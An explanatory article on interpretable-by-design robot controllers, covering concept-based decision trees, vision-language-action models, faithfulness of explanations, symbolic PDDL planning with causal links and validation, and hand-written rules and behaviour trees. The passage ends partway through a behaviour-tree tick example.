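# Interpretable-by-design robot controllers: symbolic planners, rules, decision trees and concept bottlenecks

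## Robot controllers and what makes a decision traceable

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings and its goal into actions. Some controllers consist mostly of one large neural network that turns camera images into arm movements, with no named steps in between. Others reach each decision through explicit steps, which may be a symbolic plan (a sequence of actions derived from a formal description of the task), an if-then rule, a path through a tree of yes-or-no tests, or a layer of named facts about the scene that a neural network has to fill in before the robot picks an action. Engineers call these controllers interpretable by design. Their appeal is mostly practical, because someone has to find out why a robot did the wrong thing, and the people who approve robots for factories and hospitals would prefer to find the problem before it happens.

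Explicit steps somewhere in the software don't make the whole robot readable, though. A lot depends on where they sit.

### The layers of a controller

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-jointed robot arm the job of heating bread in a microwave, with a fixed camera at the side of the workspace. The job has seven steps: open the microwave, move the bread in, close the door, set the switch, open the door again, move the bread to a plate, and close the door. Four layers of software control these steps, and most robots of this kind have similar layers.

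Perception turns camera images into a description of the scene. In the bread robot, an image-recognition network reduces each picture to 512 numbers, and a small extra layer turns these into 11 values between 0 and 1. Each value corresponds to a predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false, such as "microwave door open" or "bread inside microwave".

The next layer uses the 11 values to choose the task step. Each step is a skill, meaning a short reusable behaviour that a higher layer can call by name. The bread robot has five skills: open the microwave, close it, set the switch, move the bread into the microwave, and move the bread to the plate. This layer needs a little memory because the door is shut both just before and just after heating, so one picture doesn't show whether to set the switch or open the door. Wen and colleagues therefore built a version of the layer that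 also takes in the 11 values from the previous step.

Motion planning determines how the hand should move. A traditional planner computes a path around obstacles, but in the bread robot each skill is a separate neural network that maps images and the arm's position readings to hand movements. Motor control, the lowest level, turns those movements into forces at the joints many times a second.

Only the choice of task step is fully readable here, because it is made by a decision tree that can be printed. Perception is readable at its output, since the 11 values have names, but nobody can read how the pixels became those values. The skills are neural networks throughout. Most interpretable designs are divided this way because task steps are few, change slowly and already have names, while none of this is true of pixels and joint forces. A record of the tree's decisions can therefore explain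 why the arm reached for the door handle, but not why the gripper then slipped off it. In the experiments, whenever the tree picked a wrong skill, Wen and colleagues logged the error and ran the correct skill, so their results measure the tree's choices, not whether the robot could complete the task.

### Neural policies and VLAs

A policy maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In a neural policy, this mapping is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants (the parameters) come from training on examples rather than from a programmer.

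A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural policy that takes instructions in words. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual recipe: start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data until it puts out actions. They write the policy as

π(A | I, ℓ, q)

where I stands for the current camera images, ℓ for the written instruction and q for the readings from the robot's own body. The network assigns probabilities to A, a short run of future movements. "Heat the bread" goes in along with the pictures, a brief stretch of arm motion comes out, and the cycle repeats. In the plainest designs a single network thus does the work of perception, step choice and motion planning together. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

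Definitions of "vision-language-action model" (VLA) vary slightly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term only for systems that generate control commands directly. A large model that only picked from the bread robot's five ready-made skills would therefore not count as a VLA, though its choices would be about as hard to interpret as a VLA's.

A VLA's decisions can't be traced by reading its parameters. The bread robot's tree has parameters too, but one of them, 0.578, is used only as the threshold below which the tree treats "bread inside microwave" as false. A parameter in a VLA multiplies an intermediate quantity that has no name, the product is added to many others, and the same parameter is used in opening doors, moving bread and whatever else the robot does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts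 deep networks among the functions "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and distinguishes them from models that are opaque only because a company keeps them secret. Publishing a VLA's parameters doesn't make it traceable, because no single line in them makes the robot close the door.

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

A controller is interpretable by design if the procedure that actually produces its actions is in a form people can read.

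A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), for example, describes a method for VLAs that replaces one piece of the image or the instruction with an average value, then measures how far the model's output shifts. Applied to the bread robot's job, this might show that the patch of image around the microwave door strongly affected the output, but it wouldn't show what the network did with that patch.

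Rudin argues against relying on such accounts. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation that doesn't match must be wrong on some inputs, and the user usually doesn't know which. Even an explanation that gives the same answers can reach them from different features. Her illustration from image recognition is a heat map of the pixels a network relied on. For the same photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike.

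She concluded that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that using them often doesn't reduce accuracy as people expect. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. She granted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but held that some forms of interpretability can be added there without losing accuracy. Interpretability is harder to achieve for a robot that works from camera images, so her conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

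Post-hoc methods also have advantages. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that they let people keep the opaque model and its performance, and that they can be useful without showing how the model works. Post-hoc explanations are also, as far as anyone knows, the only kind humans give for their own decisions. He adds that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

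The label "interpretable by design" needs checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example is attention, the weights in a language network that indicate how strongly it draws on each input word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

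For the bread robot, this warning applies to the 11 values rather than the tree, which anyone can rerun by hand. Wen and colleagues trained the values both to match their names and to help predict the right skill, so the value labelled "bread on plate" may carry information beyond what its name describes. This problem is known as leakage.

### What counts as interpretable

Lipton's strictest test is simulatability, which requires that a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this for mathematical formulas by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting the correct answers.

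The bread robot's tree does well on this test. It contains about 13 yes-or-no conditions, and a typical decision passes through just under four of them. Wen and colleagues also trained a sparse linear classifier on the same 11 concepts. It scores each skill by adding up weighted values and picks the skill with the highest score. That model has about 96 nonzero weights, or about 19 per skill. A patient person could do the sums, but the decision would rest on many small contributions instead of a short chain of conditions.

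Lipton's looser test, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The linear classifier passes about as well as the tree, because each of its weights applies to a named predicate. Both fail at the step that computes the 11 values from 512 unnamed image features.

Neither test covers faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. User studies can show whether people follow an explanation, but not whether it is faithful. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable for most methods and would grade it by degree.

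*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a demanding version of traceability in terms of an intervention that overwrites one step of the model's stated reasoning and leaves the observation unchanged. If the explanation is faithful, the action changes as the new statement implies, and no other route inside the model restores the original action.

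Wen and colleagues report a case from the bread task in which the bread was already in the microwave, so the right skill was "close the microwave". The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the branch for bread that is still outside and selected "open the microwave". When the researchers set only that value to 1.0 by hand and reran the tree, it selected "close the microwave". The fault was therefore in perception rather than in the branch logic.

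### Two meanings of traceability

The record of that wrong decision is a decision trace, the chain of conditions and steps that produced one particular decision. Safety engineers use "traceability" to mean requirements traceability, which is a set of documented links from each safety requirement to the design, code and test that meet it. These links cover the whole product rather than a single action, and engineers ideally write them before the robot moves. A controller can have either kind of traceability without the other, as when a VLA has thorough requirements documents but no readable decisions, or a student's decision tree logs every branch it takes but has no written requirements.

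Still, decision traces can make the engineers' job easier. Suppose the bread robot is required never to set the microwave's switch while the door is open. The engineers must document which part of the design ensures this. With the tree, an engineer can find every leaf that selects "set the switch" and follow each path back to the root. Every path should include a test that the value for "microwave door open" is low. If one doesn't, the design doesn't ensure the requirement is met, and the engineer can see this by reading a printout of the tree.

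A learned tree could easily have such a gap. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on five recorded episodes of the task, all in the correct order, and the learning algorithm can use any predicate that happens to separate the steps in those episodes. Once the engineer has added the missing test, trial runs provide the last link. Each time the robot sets the switch, the trace shows whether the door test was on the path and what its result was, and the engineer can file the trace against the requirement.

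For a VLA, the documents can link the same requirement to trial results, but not to an identifiable part of the network. The engineer would have to add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that overrides the controller when the robot crosses a limit, and link the requirement to the monitor.

A trace shows that the value for the door was low, but not that the door was shut. The bread's value of 0.555 illustrates how a value can differ from the actual state. Working out from sensor data which predicates are true is called grounding, and a trace doesn't check its results. Certification also requires much more than traces.

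### Three hard cases

A balanced decision tree with a million leaves, where each test uses a named predicate, reaches any leaf in 20 tests, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. A 20-line trace is tedious but readable, and it records the procedure the tree actually followed. The tree therefore meets the definition for any single decision.

The tree as a whole is not simulatable, because nobody can hold a million tests in mind. Lipton suggested that simulatability might come in two subtypes, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. He also argued that neither trees nor rule lists are intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The engineer with the door requirement would now need a program to check every path to "set the switch". If a tree of that size is unbalanced,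 it can also have paths thousands of tests long, and a person could not follow even one decision along them. The common remedy is to cap the depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does to keep its trees simulatable. Wen and colleagues' cap of seven tests allows at most 128 leaves.

A complete log of a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an action, is as faithful as a record can be because it contains the whole computation. But it fails the other half of the definition. A network with 3 billion parameters performs at least one multiplication for nearly every parameter, so a person checking one multiplication per second would need about 95 years for a single pass. They would arrive at the correct arm movement without learning the reason for it, because the intermediate numbers don't stand for anything in particular. Engineers can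 still use the log to replay a failure exactly, or feed it to a post-hoc method, though anything they learn from that method is a post-hoc explanation, with the usual doubts about faithfulness.

The hardest case is a VLA that prints its next subgoal in words, such as "put the bread in the microwave". Anyone can read the subgoal, but it takes experiments to show whether it is part of the procedure that moves the arm, and the results so far are mixed.

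Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that a robot's movements can fail to carry out a correct text plan. On familiar tasks, their model's plans were correct every time, and most failures came from this mismatch. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper picked up the cream cheese.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, compared text with movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model for manipulation tasks that generates a short text before every run of ten movements. When the text described a grasp or a release, the gripper moved in the matching direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. The 76.1% is probably weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the text may describe a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object. The movements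 in the opposite direction are harder to explain this way.

Their intervention test supports the same conclusion. Across 100 episodes, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 90% with gibberish in its place and 91% with no text, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the text changed the gripper command in nearly a fifth of cases, so the text had some effect, but that effect did not follow its meaning.

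The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. Karnik and colleagues used a separate model to steer its printed reasoning towards correct statements, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 scenes, the drop was small and not statistically significant. More statements about braking led to more braking. Yet when Foutter and colleagues compared two training stages of models from the same Alpamayo family on 200 samples, the predicted path often improved while the printed reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also argue that the text can match the action in every detail and still be a rationalisation, if the model computes the action without using the text.

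*TacitVLA* (2026) lists several systems that learn from reasoning text but run without generating it. Speed is a strong motive, because generating the text can slow a policy from 3 or 4 cycles per second to fewer than one. A model that performs well without generating the text evidently doesn't need it to act.

Text has a more definite role in hierarchical VLAs, where one model writes a subgoal and a separately trained model carries it out. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, with z for the subgoal, the high-level model is π(z | I, ℓ) and the low-level model is π(A | I, q, z). The instruction ℓ is an input only to the high-level model, so it can affect the arm only through z. The low-level model also receives the images I and may act on something in them that the subgoal leaves out.

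Kadam and Parsa call this intermediate step interpretable, and it is in the sense that it shows what the robot is about to attempt, but it doesn't show why. "Close the microwave" is like a leaf of the bread robot's tree without the path that led to it. If the high-level model also prints its reasons, somebody has to test whether they accurately describe how it chose the step.

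## Symbolic task planners

Like the high-level model in a hierarchical VLA, a symbolic task planner gives the lower layers one subgoal at a time, but it plans the whole sequence before the robot moves. It plans from a written description of what each action requires and changes, so anyone with that description can look up why a step is in the plan.

### The planning task

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Towers of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs and three marked areas instead of rods. A tower of three blocks stands on the left area with the largest at the bottom, and the robot has to rebuild it on the right area. It may move only one block at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one.

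They define a planning task as

T = (E, F, O, s₀, s_g)

where E is the set of entities (here three blocks and three areas), F the predicates that can be true of them, O the operators, s₀ the initial state and s_g the goal. An operator is a symbolic action with preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the predicates it changes. A state is a list of everything that is true at one moment.

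An operator a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that all its preconditions are on the list. In the notation of Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an operator removes from the state the facts it makes false and adds the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of operators, each applicable in the state left by the previous one, that ends in a state containing the goal.

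*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for the Stanford Research Institute's robot in which each operator has a list of statements to add and a list to delete. An earlier system needed explicit statements about everything an action left unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. STRIPS treats anything an operator doesn't mention as unchanged. This keeps operators short enough to read, but it can cause errors when an operator omits a side effect, because STRIPS then plans as if that effect doesn't occur.

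Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, turned this style of description into a standard notation for a planning competition. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, was designed to express the "physics" of a task and leave out "advice" about which action to use when. Each description has a domain, which contains the predicates and operators, and a problem, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that the person writing a domain needs to understand the task but not the planner. A person reviewing the domain doesn't need to understand the planner either.

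The Hanoi domain needs a single operator:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?b ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?b ?from) (clear ?b)
                     (clear ?to) (smaller ?b ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?b ?to) (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?b ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Names with question marks are variables, and "clear" means nothing is on top. The block must be resting on the place it leaves, both the block and its destination must be clear, and the block must be smaller than the destination. The areas count as larger than every block, so the same operator covers moves onto blocks and areas.

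### Finding the seven moves

The goal is to have the large block on the right area, the medium block on the large one, and the small block on the medium one. The last two conditions are already true at the start, but the planner has to undo both before it can achieve the first.

STRIPS works from such differences. It looks for an operator that would supply the missing fact, here moving the large block to the right area, and turns that operator's unmet preconditions into subgoals. A planner can also search forwards by applying every applicable operator to the initial state, then to each new state, until one contains the goal. If it examines states in order of distance from the start, the first plan it finds is a shortest one. This search is easy with three blocks, which have only 27 legal arrangements, but each extra block triples that number, so ten blocks have 59,049.

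Many planners therefore try the states they estimate to be closest to the goal first. One common estimate comes from a relaxed version of the task in which actions never make anything false. In relaxed Hanoi, the small block moves to the right area, the medium block to the middle, and then the large block to the right area, which still counts as clear. The original facts about the tower also still hold, so three moves are enough, compared with seven in the real task.

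| Step | Block | From | To | What the step achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | medium block | right area | clears the medium block for step 2 |
| 2 | medium | large block | middle area | clears the large block for step 4 |
| 3 | small | right area | medium block | clears the right area for step 4 |
| 4 | large | left area | right area | puts the large block in its final place and clears the left area for step 5 |
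| 5 | small | medium block | left area | clears the medium block for step 6 |
| 6 | medium | middle area | large block | puts the medium block in its final place |
| 7 | small | left area | medium block | completes the tower |

Suppose someone asks why the robot put the small block on the medium one in step 3. The answer is that this freed the right area, which step 4 needs for the large block. Planning researchers call such a connection a causal link. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, writes it as an arrow from the step that supplies a fact to the step that needs it:

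step 3 —clear(right area)→ step 4

Any action that would make the fact false between the two steps threatens the link, so the planner has to schedule that action before the first step or after the second. Links also form chains. The right area was clear at the start, and step 1 filled it only because step 2 needed the medium block clear. Following the links forward from any step leads to part of the goal.

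The kind of planner in Dyer's notes records these links while it builds the plan. A planner that searches forwards doesn't, so a separate program has to extract them from the finished plan. The extracted links are strictly a post-hoc explanation, but the usual worry about such explanations hardly applies, because the links follow exactly from the operators' preconditions and effects. They show why the plan needs a step, which is probably what someone asking about step 3 wants to know, but they don't show how the search found it. Fox and colleagues argue that an estimate of the distance to the goal doesn't explain anything to a user unless it is translated into more informative terms.

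### Checking a plan and questioning it

A plan is usually much easier to check than to find. A validator goes through the steps in order, checks each precondition, applies the effects and compares the final state with the goal. For the Hanoi plan, this means checking 28 preconditions and three goal facts, which a patient person can do on paper. Fox and colleagues use VAL, a program that does this automatically and can identify the precondition that fails. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, VAL would report that the right area wasn't clear. The check doesn't depend on how the plan was produced, so it works just as well on a plan from a language model.

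Users tend to ask about alternatives. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive, meaning that the person wanted to know why the plan has one thing rather than another. The largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The total of 151 probably depends on reading an unstated "rather than not" into many of those 75. Even so, another 35 were about why the plan used one action rather than a different one at the same point.

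A causal link only partly answers a contrastive question, because another action might have supplied the same fact. In step 3, for example, putting the small block on the large one would also have cleared the right area. The software handles such questions by turning them into constraints and planning again. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) translates "why A?" into a constraint that forbids A, "why not A?" into one that requires A, and "why A rather than B?" into one that forbids A and requires B.

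If the user asks why the small block didn't go on the large one, the planner has to make that move in step 3. The new plan has eight steps instead of seven, because the planner must immediately take the small block off again. Fox and colleagues foresaw that a planner might work its way back to the original plan, and they suggest giving the user the costs of both versions. In this case, the comparison is correct but not very informative.

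The user could then forbid the robot from putting the small block on the medium one until the large block has moved. The planner would run out of options after seven arrangements and report that no plan exists. A person can see why from the rules, because the large block can move only when the other two are together on one area, with the small block on top. The planner's search produces only a list of dead ends, and Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn such an exhaustive search into a short argument.

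They had a similar problem with a plan for two rovers that collect rock, soil and image data. When they stopped Rover0 from taking the rock sample, the planner gave every job to Rover1, and the plan grew from 53 to 63 time units. The longer plan showed that using Rover0 saved time, but it didn't show why Rover0 had no other work. Rover0 had none because it couldn't reach the soil site and didn't carry the right camera.

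Krarup and colleagues note that these answers don't directly address how the planner searches. The answers also require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, including the names of actions and objects.

### When the user has the wrong picture of the robot

Someone who doesn't know the size rule would expect the Hanoi robot to finish in five moves: small block to the middle, medium block on top of it, large block to the right, then the medium and small blocks onto the large one. The seven-move plan therefore looks wasteful to them. The causal link for step 3 doesn't help much, because it explains a detour that seems unnecessary to someone who hasn't been told the size rule.

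Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, developed a method for finding it. Let M^R be the robot's model of the task, M^H the person's idea of that model, C(π, M) the cost of plan π under model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan under M. The robot owes the person an explanation when

C(π, M^R) = C*(M^R), but C(π, M^H) > C*(M^H)

The explanation is a set of corrections to M^H that makes π optimal in that model too. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats a bare "why this plan?" as a comparison with all other plans, which helps explain why the plan has to be optimal and not just workable. A program searches for the smallest such set by changing one precondition, effect or other fact in M^H at a time. For Hanoi, the only correction needed is that a block must be smaller than whatever it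 is placed on.

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. To carry a block across the room, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. The user's model lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The first fact is enough to explain why the robot tucks its arm. But if the user later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, and still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. They therefore define a stricter kind of explanation that later corrections cannot undermine, but it requires more detail.

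The method depends on strong assumptions. The program needs the user's model as a PDDL description, which Chakraborti and colleagues assume it already has, although they say a robot would have to learn it in practice. They also assume that the user can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner could. If the program's version of the user's model is wrong, it may correct a mistake the user hasn't made.

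A more serious concern is that the program always treats the robot's model as correct. If the user is right and the robot's model is wrong, the program will present the error to the user as a correction. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for further dialogue in which the user has the robot's model changed instead, but the program doesn't determine which model needs changing.

### From the plan to the arm's movements

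Nilsson and Fikes already distinguished an operator, which the planner uses, from the routine that moves the robot. In task and motion planning, the routine is typically a motion planner that looks for a collision-free path for each step. If it finds none, perhaps because the blocks on the middle area are in the way, the task planner receives this as a new fact and looks for another sequence. Geometry can therefore affect the plan, but only through facts that have a name in the domain.

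Duggan and colleagues instead implement each operator with a learned skill. A classical planner produces the sequence of operators, and an object detector estimates the blocks' positions from two camera views. Each operator then calls its own neural policy, trained on demonstrations of that operator. Each skill consists of shorter stages, and a learned termination condition determines when each stage ends.

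As with the bread robot, the trace has no detail below the level of the skill. For step 3, it can show that the planner called the skill for putting the small block on the medium one, and when that skill ended. It does not cover the decision that a stage is finished, because that decision is learned. The symbolic state is also less detailed than the scene. A small block balanced on the edge of the medium one satisfies the same predicate as one in the centre, although it may fall off before step 5.

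A filter limits hidden behavior in the skills by passing each one only the positions of the objects relevant to its operator. Unlike the low-level model in a hierarchical VLA, a skill for placing the small block on the medium one therefore has no information about the large block.

### Who writes the domain

Someone has to write the operators, and most jobs need more than one. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) calls this a significant bottleneck. It takes expertise, and a handwritten description needs changing whenever the task, the objects, the surroundings or the robot's abilities change. Some difficulties are subtle. For example, when a robot changes engine oil, the oil cap is on the engine at both the start and the end. If the goal requires only that the cap be on the engine, it is true from the start, and the planner returns an empty plan. Whoever writes the description has to add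 a predicate such as "the cap has been opened once". The bread robot's memory solves much the same problem.

PDDL-ART uses a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text) to write the PDDL from one demonstration. The model receives images of the demonstration, the recorded positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, a short description of the task, and just the names of the available actions. It must then produce the predicates, the actions' preconditions and effects, the initial state and the goal.

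The draft then goes through a series of checks. When one fails, the model gets the error message and makes a small correction. VAL checks the syntax, and a classical planner checks that a plan exists and isn't empty. The vision-language model compares the initial state with the first image, and the plan with the task description. Next, the simulated robot carries out the plan. If that works, the system matches each action to the most similar stretch of the demonstration, and the vision-language model judges whether the action's preconditions and effects held in both the simulation and the demonstration. Where images aren't enough, it can call tools that measure distances or look up earlier truth values.

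Kamale and Berenson tested PDDL-ART on six simulated tasks, with ten trials each. Four involved an engine: checking the oil level, opening and closing the oil cap, changing the filter and changing the oil. In the other two, the robot fetched items for cooking, and the longer one took 37 actions. With GPT-5.5 as the vision-language model, PDDL-ART's final plan matched the demonstrated task in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%). When the researchers prompted the same model to reason step by step and write the action sequence directly, it succeeded in 47 of 60 (78.3%). Eight of PDDL-ART's nine additional successes came from changing the filter and changing the oil.

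The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of PDDL, because the direct planner got no feedback from execution. Without corrections, PDDL-ART matched the task in 55% of trials. With all the pre-execution checks it reached 76.7%, still slightly below the direct planner. PDDL-ART's lead therefore comes from running the plan and correcting the PDDL files afterward. A direct planner might also improve if it could see where its first attempt failed, but Kamale and Berenson didn't test that.

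Each PDDL-ART domain covers only the task in its demonstration. The method assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant and that actions have predictable outcomes, and it can't express durations or quantities. The demonstration must also include object positions, which a simulator provides automatically but someone would have to measure in a real workshop. Corrections can also stop the planner from finding a plan. On the longest task, it found one in all ten trials before the execution stage but in only nine after it.

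A domain written by a neural model may not keep the advantages of one that engineers wrote and reviewed. The planner, the causal links and VAL work as before, and anyone can still read the file, but there is less reason to believe the operators are correct. After the pre-execution checks, the planner produced plans that didn't match the demonstrated task in 12 of the 60 trials, including one empty plan. The causal links in such a plan can all be correct according to its domain. Albinhassan and colleagues likewise note that generated domains can look plausible and still have the wrong meaning.

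A single successful demonstration is weak evidence about preconditions. If a Fetch robot tucks its arm and drives off, the recording is consistent with tucking being either necessary or just a habit, and running the same plan again won't show which. The model that wrote the domain also does much of the checking, so it can overlook the same error in both steps. Duggan and colleagues' system also learns its operators from demonstrations, but people label the transitions between states, and a logic solver rather than a neural network derives the operators from them. This makes invented details less likely, but the demonstrations still provide no evidence about situations they don't cover.

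A review by engineers would restore much of the missing confidence, and reviewing a few operators should take far less time than writing them. The reviewer would have to notice missing preconditions, but that is probably harder than spotting a wrong one. Kamale and Berenson evaluated the plans, not how many faults a reader would catch. Someone would also have to review the file again each time the model rewrites it for a new task.

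### Valid plans from wrong operators

Engineers also leave things out of domains. If the Hanoi domain lacked the precondition (clear ?b), the planner would return a one-step plan that moves the large block to the right area. That area is clear, and in the model the other two blocks stay on top of the large one, so the move achieves the goal. VAL would accept the plan, but on a real table the gripper would grab the bottom block and the tower would probably fall over.

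The main objection to relying on validated plans is that validation checks a plan against the domain rather than against the world. Albinhassan and colleagues built a planner that can only produce plans whose steps are applicable under its domain, but they state that this guarantee carries over to the robot's surroundings only if the domain is sound and the system has identified the objects correctly.

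The usual reply is that the robot should check its progress as it carries out the plan. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* argues that a robot must do this whenever its software can't fully model its surroundings. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program that carries out only the parts of a plan that the task still needs. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored plans in a table where the robot's software can look up the facts that the remaining steps depend on. In effect, this uses causal links to monitor the plan as well as explain it.

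Fox and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle whose software checks new observations against a list of the facts its plan relies on. At time 215, the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected as expected. A step scheduled for time 401 needed that connection, so the system replanned well in advance and could identify the fact that had changed.

Monitoring depends on the quality of the information it receives. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) assumes that new information reaches the SIPE planning system already in the form of predicates, so perception has to produce them.

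Replanning also doesn't fix a wrong operator. With (clear ?b) missing, the monitor would detect that the medium block was no longer on the large one. The planner might then rebuild the tower from the scattered blocks, but it would produce the same one-step plan the next time it had to move a tower.

A person or program therefore has to repair the domain. PDDL-ART attempts this automatically when an action fails. It gives the vision-language model the failed action, the steps before it and the current PDDL files, and asks for a minimal correction. In the Hanoi domain, the repair is a single precondition, whereas a VLA has no comparable line to correct. An engineer can read the repair and run all the earlier plans through VAL again to find any that depended on the fault.

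But monitoring can detect this kind of fault only after an action has gone wrong. This does little harm when a robot topples blocks, but a surgical robot can't safely discover a missing precondition through failure. Its planning operators need to be checked against the real procedure before it runs its first plan.

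## Hand-written rules, state machines and behaviour trees

Many robots follow instructions that an engineer has written in advance for each situation, as if-then rules, a state machine or a behaviour tree. The robot doesn't have to plan a sequence of actions, but it can only handle situations for which someone has written a response.

### Three notations

An if-then rule pairs a condition with an action. For a robot arm that moves parts from a bin to a tray, one rule might be "if the gripper is empty and the bin isn't, pick up a part." The controller repeatedly checks its rules and carries out the actions of those whose conditions are true. When the conditions of two rules with incompatible actions are both true, the controller needs a way to choose between them, usually a priority number or the order of the rules.

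A finite state machine also stores its current state. The arm is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states, such as "picking", "carrying" or "waiting". Each state has its own transitions, rules that apply only in that state and lead to another one. The same sensor reading can therefore have different effects in different states.

Factories commonly run such logic on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. In ladder logic, a PLC notation modelled on relay wiring diagrams, each rung is in effect an if-then rule. For jobs with a fixed order, engineers can instead draw a state machine as a chart of steps and transitions. They can also build one from ladder rungs by storing the current step as a number, but then readers have to know which step each number stands for.

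A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and skills that the controller re-evaluates from the top at a regular rate. Game developers invented it to control computer characters. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) points out that a behaviour tree doesn't represent the current state of execution explicitly. It works out which skill to run on each pass, whereas a state machine moves from one state to the next.

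The difference matters most for interruptions. If a person can walk into the robot's cell at any moment, a simple state machine needs a transition to "waiting" from every other state, and a way back. A machine with n states can have up to n(n − 1) transitions, so 10 states allow 90 and 100 states allow 9,900. Nesting states inside a larger one reduces the number, because one transition can then leave the whole group. A behaviour tree needs only one extra branch, placed ahead of the others, to handle the interruption. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, give this as one reason behaviour trees have displaced hand-written state machines across robotics.

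A planner computes its sequence of steps from operators, so its causal links show what each step is for. A hand-written controller's trace shows which condition selected a skill, but the skill's purpose may be found only in a design document or the engineer's memory. The two approaches can be combined. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions PlanSys2, which uses behaviour trees to carry out plans from a PDDL planner.

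A decision tree like the bread robot's also starts from the root each time, but it finishes once it selects a skill and doesn't track whether that skill is still running or has failed.

### Two ticks of a behaviour tree

The controller works through the tree from the root downwards each time it receives a regular signal called a tick, perhaps ten times a second. Every node it reaches returns success, failure or running to its parent. A condition returns success if it is true and failure if it isn't. A skill returns running while it is under way, then success or failure.

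A sequence node ticks its children from left to right. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and returns that value to its own parent, so it succeeds only if all its children do. A fallback node, also called a selector, stops at the first child that returns success or running, and fails only if all its children fail. In the classical form described in *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021), both nodes keep ticking earlier children while a later one is running.

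The bin robot could use this tree, with earlier children higher up:

```
fetch a part (sequence)
├─ keep clear of people (fallback)
│  ├─ cell empty?            condition
│  └─ hold still             skill
├─ have the part (fallback)
│  ├─ part in gripper?       condition
│  └─ pick part from bin     skill
└─ put part on tray          skill
```

It has the same layout as an example in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), where the first branch gets the robot into a safe area and the second moves an object to its goal.

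At tick 40, the arm is reaching into the bin and the cell is empty. By tick 41, a person has walked in. The controller logs the value that each node returned:

| Node | Tick 40 | Tick 41 |
|---|---|---|
| cell empty? | success | failure |
| hold still | not ticked | running |
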